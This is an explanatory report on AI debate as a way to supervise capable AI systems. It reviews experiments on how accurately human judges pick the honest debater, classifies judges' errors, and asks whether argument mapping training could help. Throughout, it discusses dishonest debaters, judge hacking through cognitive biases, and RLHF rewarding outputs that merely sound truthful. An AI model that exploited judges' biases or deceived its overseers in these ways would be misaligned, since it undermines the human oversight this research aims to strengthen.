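# Can argument mapping training make people better judges of AI debate?

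## What are AI debate, its human judge and argument mapping?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise artificial intelligence systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, often a person who could not have answered it alone, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that if judges reliably reward the truthful side, AI systems trained this way should learn to argue honestly. Argument mapping, which is older and developed separately, means drawing an argument as a diagram of claims, with lines that show which claims support or oppose which. Teachers of critical thinking use it to train reasoning. Irving and Askell (2019) connected the two in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they asked whether people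 can learn to judge debates better and named argument mapping as one kind of training to try.

### Why people need help to supervise AI

Human judgement enters AI training at every stage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that people curate the data, say which outputs they prefer, audit finished systems and oversee them in use. The best-known technique for using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell a true output from a false one, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

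This is already a practical matter. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) notes that AI systems increasingly outperform people in competition mathematics and coding. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Outputs are also getting longer, and people check them under time pressure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the human at the end of the chain the emerging weak link, because that person's errors become part of what the system learns.

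Irving and his co-authors sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can label a photograph, so an AI system can learn by imitation. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body but can see whether the robot landed one. In the hard cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to find, and a second AI system might help by pointing it out. That criticism may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply. If the two systems keep responding to each other, the exchange becomes a debate. Debate is one of a family of methods, known as scalable oversight, for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

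### One debate, from question to verdict

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a simple form of the procedure. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, including supersonic aircraft. One question was whether American policy towards supersonic aviation in the 1970s limited an existing market (correct) or amounted to exploratory research (incorrect).

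The experimenters assigned one answer to each of two copies of the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote an argument of up to about 100 words at the same time, so neither could see what the other was writing. They read the transcript so far before writing again in the next round. The full debate was roughly 600 words long. Before reading the debate, the judge picked an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. After reading it, the judge picked again, and this second choice was the verdict.

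Michael and colleagues gave the judge more to do. Their debaters were mostly people, many of them from a university debating team, who stood in for the capable AI systems of the future. The debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation from the story, highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could put questions to both sides, stated a probability for each answer at every turn, and decided when to stop. The score for judging was

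S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops after two extra rounds with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer, the score is about −3.4. The rule makes honest probabilities the best policy, and those probabilities let researchers measure calibration, meaning how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right.

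In the original proposal, each AI system states its own answer, and both may state the same one, so neither has to argue for something false. Experiments assign the answers instead, because testing whether honesty wins requires someone to lie, and human debaters in particular may be reluctant to. Irving and colleagues therefore designated one honest player and one liar in their own first test, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, a system trained to play well would end up honest.

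### What the verdict is for

A verdict can help a person choose an answer, but the proposal was to use it to train the debaters. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, and both debaters adjust to win more often, so over many games they get better at whatever persuades the judge. After training, the system can answer questions without debating. Having people judge every game would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested that people judge some of the games and that a model trained on their verdicts judge the rest.

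In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. One player wrote a solution and the other criticised it. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If the solution received six votes, its writer got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

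A mistaken verdict in a courtroom is one wrong outcome, but in training it also teaches the system, by rewarding the argument that fooled the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that the two kinds of error are unequal. Rejecting a good answer withholds a reward, whereas accepting a bad one teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

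To test whether the opponent in a debate helps the judge, researchers compare judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer, with and without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the condition without one. A single expert argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The expert's answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. The expert gets twice the space per turn that a debater gets, which keeps the amount of argument equal. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable expert.

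Elasky and colleagues observe that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have given can make consultancy look artificially bad, and debate better by comparison. They instead let the consultant choose its own answer, which is called open consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer side by side. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the debaters' replies to each other. This is useful for a judge in training to know, because following replies is a different skill from comparing two speeches.

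### Why everything rests on the judge

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and Askell give the example of two AI systems recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The systems have not discussed beaches, jet lag or the price of flights, but if both are good at predicting which lines of argument will succeed, the one they followed is evidence about the ones they left out.

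Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they take to solve. Replace the person with a judging procedure H that is limited but reliable: it runs in a reasonable ("polynomial") time and returns yes or no. On its own, H can settle only the questions q that it can work out directly, H(q). If an AI system supplies a supporting statement x, then H merely has to check it, and the answer is yes when

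∃x H(q, x),

that is, when some x exists that H accepts. Now let an opponent respond with y. The answer is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

when there is an x that H still accepts whatever the opponent says. Longer debates extend the formula. With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

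Counting prime numbers shows where this power comes from. Suppose one player, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below a billion. Her opponent, Bob, makes her say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. At least one of those figures must also be false, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way, and keep going. After about thirty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime.

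Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, which could fail because people are often less reliable than H at checking the small thing left for the judge to decide. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic, and a debate can end up depending on a premise that both AI systems know is true but the judge rejects. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the way AI systems presented an argument could shift human verdicts towards a side, whether that side was right or wrong. Researchers call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit such weaknesses. Irving and colleagues inferred from the mathematics that, above some level of judging ability, the debaters' skill is the only practical limit, but they did not know whether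 people reach that level. They listed several remedies and suggested, in a single line, that people might learn to be better judges.

### Irving and Askell's questions

A year later Irving and Askell made the judge their main subject. They argued that machine learning researchers could not settle the matter by themselves and that social scientists could start at once, with people playing all the parts. They posed seven questions:

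1. How well do people judge by default, without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does the ability to judge carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people be trained to judge better?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters make judging easier?
7. How can several judges work together to improve the result?

Under the fourth, Irving and Askell list peer review, practice, debiasing, "formal training such as argument mapping", expert panels and tournaments as candidates, and ask which works best. They don't explain how mapping would help or give evidence for it. No experiment appears to have trained people in mapping and then tested them as judges of AI debate.

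The third question also matters for training, because debate is meant for subjects on which nobody can check the judge's decisions, and a skill that works only on the practice material would be of little use. Irving and Askell were cautiously hopeful. They noted that expertise often fails to generalise, but that judging an argument differs from knowing a subject, so the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over to new subjects even where knowledge does not. They also thought a serious programme could need thousands or tens of thousands of people, which favours training that is cheap to give.

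The value of any training depends on their conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. An honest debater can improve the accuracy of a judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, or one who can check a fact but would not know which fact to check. A judge who welcomes misleading evidence and resists correction gives the debaters a reason to supply more of it, so debate makes that judge less accurate. If the conjecture is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. A small improvement could then matter enormously for a judge just below the threshold and hardly at all for one far below it.

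Irving and Askell said that the threshold is "only intuition". The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In either case, training would bring gradual or patchy gains instead of a sudden change from harm to benefit.

Irving and Askell based their hope for training on a comparison with forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Their success could be traced to particular methods, and it improved with careful practice. Irving and Askell imagined that researchers might likewise find "superjudges", train them or assemble them into teams. The analogy is weakest on feedback, because events eventually show whether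 a forecast was right, while the debates that matter most concern questions whose answers cannot be checked any other way. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. Researchers can then measure judges' skill, but this does not show whether that skill carries over to harder questions.

### What an argument map contains

An argument map breaks a piece of reasoning into single claims and shows how they bear on one another. The passport dispute from the holiday example makes a small one:

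- Claim: Bali is out.
  - Reason for the claim: your passport will not arrive in time, and (unstated) you cannot enter Bali without one.
    - Objection to the reason: an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The claim at the top is the conclusion. A reason is whatever somebody offers in its support, and an objection is whatever counts against a claim or a reason. The reason here has two parts, which are co-premises because they support the conclusion only together. If one fails, the other no longer supports it. A late passport is no obstacle if travellers do not need one, and somebody whose passport has come can meet the entry rule. The entry rule is also an implicit premise, a claim that the argument needs but does not state. The objection has an implicit premise too, that the journey is more than two weeks away.

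If somebody added that Bali costs too much, that would be an independent reason. It would have its own line to the conclusion and would support it even if the passport arrived tomorrow. The distinction helps the reader see how much an objection weakens the argument. Refuting one co-premise defeats the whole reason it belongs to but leaves any independent reason in place.

Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, trace argument diagrams to the chart method that Wigmore published in 1913 for summarising the evidence in legal cases. The next landmark was Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which offered a scheme for everyday arguments that formal logic did little to explain. A datum supports a claim through a warrant, the principle that justifies the step, and the warrant may have its own backing. In the holiday example, the late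 passport is the datum, the entry rule is the warrant and the immigration law behind it is the backing. Teachers of critical thinking still use the scheme widely. Freeman revised and extended it in 1991, and most computer models of argument are based on his version.

People now do much of the drawing with software. Rationale, a program that lays out reasoning as a tree, separates independent reasons from co-premises, but its maps become unwieldy for large debates. Kialo, a public website for structured disagreement, can handle large debates but uses a much simpler model of what an argument contains. OVA, an academic tool, is more flexible and has had over 100,000 users.

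The programs differ partly because the theories behind them differ. Hahn and colleagues conclude that even a moderately complex text usually has no single underlying structure, so two competent analysts may map the same passage differently without either being wrong. They therefore recommend assessing a map by how well it serves the task at hand. For the judge of a debate, that task is to pick the correct answer.

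## How well do people judge AI debates without special training?

In experiments since 2022, people judging debates have picked the correct answer between 58% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest figure comes from members of the public who each judged a single debate on an unfamiliar topic. The highest comes from judges whom researchers trained on the task and then selected. The two groups also saw different material, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were and what they saw.

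### Arguments about a story the judge could skim

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments. It tested a very reduced form of debate, in which neither writer responded to the other's argument. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with up to three short extracts from the story.

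The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story, far too little to read it. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On those, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they saw only the story, 73.3% when they also saw the extracts, and 71.7% when they saw both the extracts and the arguments, so the extracts helped but the arguments added nothing further. When the researchers later surveyed 91 of the judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading.

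Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals by hiring writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of the 32 freelancers they tried out, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain if they were unsure. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly without arguments, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% with arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The researchers then changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, and the arguments still made no difference.

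Michael and colleagues later offered some reasons for these null results. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention. The people writing the arguments also knew the exchange would end after at most one rebuttal, so they never had to defend a false claim against repeated challenges.

### Debates about a text the judge could not see

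Michael and colleagues therefore did not let judges read the story, and let them decide how long each debate ran. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so judges usually started with little idea which answer was correct.

The judges had relevant experience, though. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team who had competed for at least a year, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The judges learned the correct answer after every session.

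These judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Some questions turned out to be flawed or arguable, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. The opponent mattered most when the expert was lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

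When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate no longer helped judges, who were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a lone GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It also reused quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison of debate and consultancy. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, so the mix of participants and their experience differed between the two. After they adjusted for differences between judges, debate still had an advantage, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487, with the usual threshold at 0.05).

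In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same ten-point advantage with AI debaters. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and having a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words.

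Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid annotators and kept 21, selecting them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. These judges then worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before the test, in which each received 47 questions and no feedback. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People given only the question and the two answers scored 60%.

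Half of the designs in that experiment let the judge question the AI systems, and half gave the judge a finished transcript. Accuracy in debates was the same either way. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to benefit from steering the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. The result is encouraging for training that works on written arguments, because only reading the debate did not make judges less accurate in this setting.

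The two experiments also recorded how confident the judges were. Khan and colleagues found their judges underconfident in debates. Discarding every verdict held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence, but only up to about 90% reported confidence. Above that, their judges were overconfident, and those who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Such errors are hard to catch later because nobody has a reason to recheck a verdict that seemed nearly certain.

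### Judges who already believe something

When a debate is about a story hidden from the judge, the judge has no opinion to defend. People who supervise AI systems will usually have opinions about the subject or the system, and the more recent experiments include judges with such opinions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues, who based their own experiment partly on this one, report that Rahman's judges gained less from debate than their own did, though Rahman's judges also started from a higher level.

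Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a belief about the AI system itself by telling 192 online participants that a chatbot was usually but not always correct. Each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The chatbot, a version of GPT-3.5, had the right answer to exactly three of the four. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. Before questioning the chatbot, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a single-turn debate. All participants then questioned the chatbot freely and answered again.

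Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and those who had not at 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

Participants were much less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Each participant saw exactly one question that the chatbot got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 cases correctly (37.5%), compared with about 82% of the other questions. Only the cases where the chatbot was wrong test supervision, and in those cases the rival arguments did help: participants who had read them were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The group that read both arguments was also less well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other group. The Brier score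 measures the error in stated probabilities, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group deferred confidently to a chatbot that was usually right.

They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant had overcome a wrong answer. In 40 of them, the participant noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot switched to the correct answer. Most of the rest were slips or guesses.

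The most recent experiment, by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, comes closest to showing how ordinary people judge debates between current AI systems. Its judges were English speakers recruited online, with no training, no practice and no source to consult. Each read one debate on a subject such as nuclear fusion or quantum computing. About half started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never been developed.

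Among the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the same question before and after, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debates pushed judges towards the truth, though the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show this. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if its members had merely become confused and started guessing. But guessing would have led judges to abandon right and wrong answers at similar rates. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. In consultancy, the rates were similar, with 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right switching.

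The 92 judges who read a debate had a final score of 57.6%, which is within the margin of error of chance (50%). The nine-point difference from the final score in consultancy has a margin of error of about fifteen points either way, so these two groups alone are not enough to establish that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy does. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, to test whether what they had learned would carry over. They scored 58.4%, which was also not significantly above chance.

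### Why the scores do not share a scale

| Experiment | Judges | What the judge could consult | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with rival arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | The story, for 90 seconds | 73.3% (extracts, no arguments) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | The story, for up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (extracts, no arguments) | 72.2% |
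| Michael and colleagues | 19 student debaters and researchers | Genuine quotations | 74% (human consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected annotators | Genuine quotations | 78% (AI consultancy) | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants | A chatbot known to be usually right | 69% (chatbot only) | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 online participants | Nothing | 48.8% (AI consultancy) | 57.6% |

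The figures in the last column can't be used as a ranking, partly because some judges had more room to improve than others. People who could skim the story were already right about three times in four, whereas Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many judges who started out wrong.

The comparison conditions also had different baselines. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. The judges scored 74%, which means they rejected many of the false arguments. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, always agreeing with the chatbot would have scored 75%, so participants who scored 69% did worse by using their own judgment.

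Evidence may matter even more. In the hidden-text experiments, a debater could prove that a sentence was in the story, and the judge could rely completely on that proof. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the judge would be unable to tell. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment could not offer such proof.

Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. Rival arguments clearly helped judges who couldn't read the source but could trust the quotations, and made no difference for judges who could read the source themselves. For members of the public judging unsupported claims, the improvement was modest and uncertain. The scores of 84% and 88% came from practised judges whom researchers had selected in various ways. They also had verified quotations, so these results don't show how much of their success was due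 to skill.

### How judges go wrong

A remedy for bad judging has to address the mistakes judges make. Michael and colleagues give the most detailed list of these mistakes. They examined every session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong. They often gave one session several labels, so the percentages for each label cannot be added up. The percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so a single debate changes a figure by about four points.

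In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong (nine debates), the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge failed to take it in. In 21%, the honest debater did not respond to the other side at all. Some debates fell into both groups.

One of the published transcripts shows how a judge can overlook an argument and then recover. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own scheme, and the false answer was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. In the first round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which two Cubans were arrested and a cache of small arms was found. The judge was nevertheless 70% confident in the false answer, saying that this debater had not mentioned arms. After the debater protested, the judge reread the transcript and admitted the mistake. By the end,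 the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came from later in the story and that the opponent had not contested any of it.

Judges sometimes erred through haste or carelessness. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, the judge gave a verdict after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8% the judge changed sides and stopped at once. The scoring rule should have discouraged this, because for a judge at 90% confidence, another round was worth its small penalty if it raised that confidence by as little as two percentage points. Michael and colleagues suspect that the rule didn't account for the effort of reading on, and they suggest requiring another round in such cases. In 17% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had misread the question.

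Superficial features also swayed some judges. In the debates they judged wrongly, the researchers blamed the judge's reaction to surface behaviour in 13% of cases and to rhetoric and style in 8%. In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that ten extra words in an argument raised the rate at which judges chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and each additional extract raised it by 4.2. Correct and incorrect arguments were equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was right.

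**Weak inferences.** A judge can read attentively and still accept a conclusion that the reasons do not support. In one story from the two-turn experiment, an alien ship has captured some people, and the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted this and inferred that the masters were bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine and the remark about bounty hunters is plausible, but many other captors would want the same thing, and these ones wanted to study their prisoners.

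Michael and colleagues had no label for this kind of bad inference, so their results don't show how often judges fall for it. The closest label was "misled by intuition", which they applied to seven (29%) of the debates that judges got wrong. In these, the dishonest debater had played on something the judge was inclined to believe. Some of these errors may have come from a bad inference and others from an assumption the judge already held. How often judges accept bad inferences matters because telling good inferences from bad ones is much of what courses in reasoning try to teach.

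**Facts the judge could not check.** The most common label was for a mistake by the debaters. In 46% of the wrong debates, the honest side failed to present important evidence when it was needed, so the judge could not weigh it. Missing evidence was the main problem for judges in consultancy, where in 52% of the wrong verdicts the judge never managed to extract the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues reviewed their own judges' mistakes and reached the same two conclusions. Their judges went wrong in debates mostly because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

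The difficulty is worse without quotations. In Carro and colleagues' debate on American supersonic policy, the honest side cited Concorde's commercial flights from 1976 as proof that there had been a market to restrict. The opponent replied that research had shown commercial supersonic flight to be unworkable, and that nobody can ban something that does not exist. That last step is sound if its premise is true, so a reader who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which AI system is making things up.

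Letting people search for the facts may not be enough. In a second study, which involved no debate, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check an AI system's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The AI system was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they also had an AI-written list of points to check. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

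Of the 92 debate judges in Carro and colleagues' study, 45 held a false general belief about the subject. Only 20% of these 45 chose the correct specific answer before the debate, and 44% did afterwards. Among the 47 whose general belief was true, the figure rose from 62% to 70%. Debate therefore helped the judges with false beliefs more, but 25 of them still gave the wrong answer after reading a correct argument for the right one. The data do not show whether they misunderstood that argument, disbelieved its facts or discounted it because it conflicted with what they already believed.

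Finally, in 13% of the wrong debates in Michael and colleagues' analysis, the question itself was defective. Better judges would not have helped there.

### How much judges differ, and whether they improve

If some untrained people already judge very well, training has a level to aim for. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and that everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. However, the average participant judged only about eight debates, so equally good judges will have scored differently by chance. The team's statistical model makes some allowance for this, and it still shows a real difference between judges, though a smaller one than a perfect record suggests. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation above the average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below about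 79%.

It is less clear which skills set the better judges apart. In the one-turn experiment, crowdworkers who scored well when shown arguments also tended to score well when shown only the story (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). This might reflect quick searching or general diligence as much as skill at judging arguments. Recchia and colleagues tested their participants' reasoning after the main task. Accuracy on that task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), and did not correlate reliably with scores on a test of resisting a tempting first answer. Each person answered only four questions, so accuracy was a crude measure of judging skill, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the syllogism test, the closest these experiments came to measuring pure reasoning, predicted very little of the difference in accuracy.

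Practice has brought only small gains where researchers have measured its effect. In the one-turn experiment, workers learned after each question whether they had been right. Those who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition improved by about four percentage points between their first ten and their last ten. They improved just as much without arguments to read, so they were probably getting used to the task rather than becoming better judges of argument.

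Michael and colleagues went further and met regularly to discuss wrong verdicts. The lessons they recorded are mostly tactics for questioning a lone expert, such as asking for the text surrounding a quotation, demanding evidence against the other answer, and not trusting somebody merely for being responsive. The participants had already judged many debates by the time these meetings became regular, so we can't tell from their scores how much the discussions helped. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback during their test so that learning would not affect the results.

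### Which of these errors argument mapping could reach

Mapping would most obviously help with missed arguments, since a judge who must place every claim on the map can't easily skip one. In the Pashkov debate, the judge would have had to enter the cache of small arms under the honest side's answer before complaining that it was absent.

In Michael and colleagues' data, that means nine of the 24 debates that judges got wrong. If mapping had prevented all nine errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the estimated limit of 92.5%. This figure is generous because some of those debates carried other labels too, and a judge who had noticed the argument might still have gone wrong for another reason. If mapping prevented half of the nine errors, the gain would be about three percentage points.

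Mapping might also help in the seven debates where an intuition misled the judge, if writing out an unstated assumption made the judge question it. With these included, mapping could address between nine and 16 of the 24 errors (38% to 67%), depending on how many debates have both labels. Reaching the lower figure requires only that judges read more attentively, but reaching the upper one depends on the hope that mapping would also help them evaluate arguments.

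The five debates in which the honest side failed to respond are harder to classify. A map would make the missing response more obvious, so a judge who uses one and treats unanswered claims as conceded could be more likely to pick the wrong answer. A map also wouldn't supply the evidence that honest debaters left out in 11 of the 24 debates, or help a reader determine whether Concorde existed.

These shares come from experienced debaters judging other people's arguments about stories. No comparable breakdown exists for the members of the public in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who read quickly and whose mistakes probably had more to do with prior beliefs and facts they couldn't check. The mix of mistakes will also change as AI debaters improve. Michael and colleagues expect skilled honest debaters to stop leaving out important evidence, which would remove the largest source of error in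 their debates. Dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and judges would then be responsible for a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

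## What would a judge trained in argument mapping do differently?

A judge trained in mapping would break a transcript into its separate claims before deciding who won. Teachers developed this method for single passages of prose, such as a letter to a newspaper. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder list eight steps in their chapter of *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), edited by Blair. Students number the claims, find the conclusion, cut repetition, merge claims that make the same point, put general claims above specific ones, keep each row of the map at a similar level of generality, add missing premises, and check which premises depend on each other.

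A debate has two sides, and each responds to the other, so a judge would have to adapt these steps. A version for debates could run as follows:

1. Find the two main claims, which are the rival answers.
2. List the reasons that each side gives for its own answer.
3. Separate co-premises from independent reasons.
4. Write in the implicit premises.
5. Attach each objection, and each rebuttal (an objection to an objection), to the exact claim it attacks.
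6. Mark any objection that the other side had a chance to answer and didn't.
7. Weigh only the claims on which the verdict turns.

### Where the skill lies

Most people could do the first two steps without training. Separating co-premises from independent reasons is harder. ReasoningLab, which publishes tutorials for the mapping program Rationale, calls it one of the biggest challenges in argument mapping. To tell them apart, a judge can suppose that one claim is false and ask whether the others still support the conclusion.

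Critical Thinking Skills BV's *Argument Mapping* (2013), a two-page rule sheet, gives two rules for finding implicit premises. Under the Rabbit Rule, every important term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of an empty hat. Under the Holding Hands Rule, a term that appears in one premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. Davies and colleagues apply both rules to the argument that the painting *Blue Poles* will not have lasting popular appeal because art must represent the world to have it. *Blue Poles* appears in the conclusion but not the premise, and representing the world appears only in the premise. The missing premise must therefore be that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world, a claim others can dispute once somebody has written it down.

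Placing objections also takes practice. *Socratrees* (Jeuris, 2018) lists several ways to attack an argument. A critic can dispute a premise, accept the premise but deny that it is relevant, or argue separately for the opposite conclusion. Each kind of objection belongs in a different place on the map. *Representing the Structure of a Debate* (Harrell, 2022) reports that philosophy students struggle at first to tell which claim a criticism targets.

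Harrell's example is a 1948 radio debate in which Frederick Copleston, a Jesuit priest, argued for the existence of God against the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell said that Copleston's arguments failed, but did not try to show that God does not exist. He first attacked the idea of a being that must exist, and then one particular premise. A judge who expected a case against God's existence would look for an argument that Russell never made.

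The judge should also be careful with unanswered objections. Many computer models of debate accept an argument only if accepted arguments rebut every attack on it. Harrell objects that this lets the last attack win by default, and that the side making it may not have made the best case. An unanswered objection may be weak, so the judge still has to decide how much it damages the argument. The judge should also check that a reply was possible. In Carro and colleagues' debates, for example, neither side could answer a point that the other first raised in the final round.

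### A worked example

In the following invented debate, system A argues that a village bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and system B argues that it can't. The judge knows nothing about bridges and can't look anything up.

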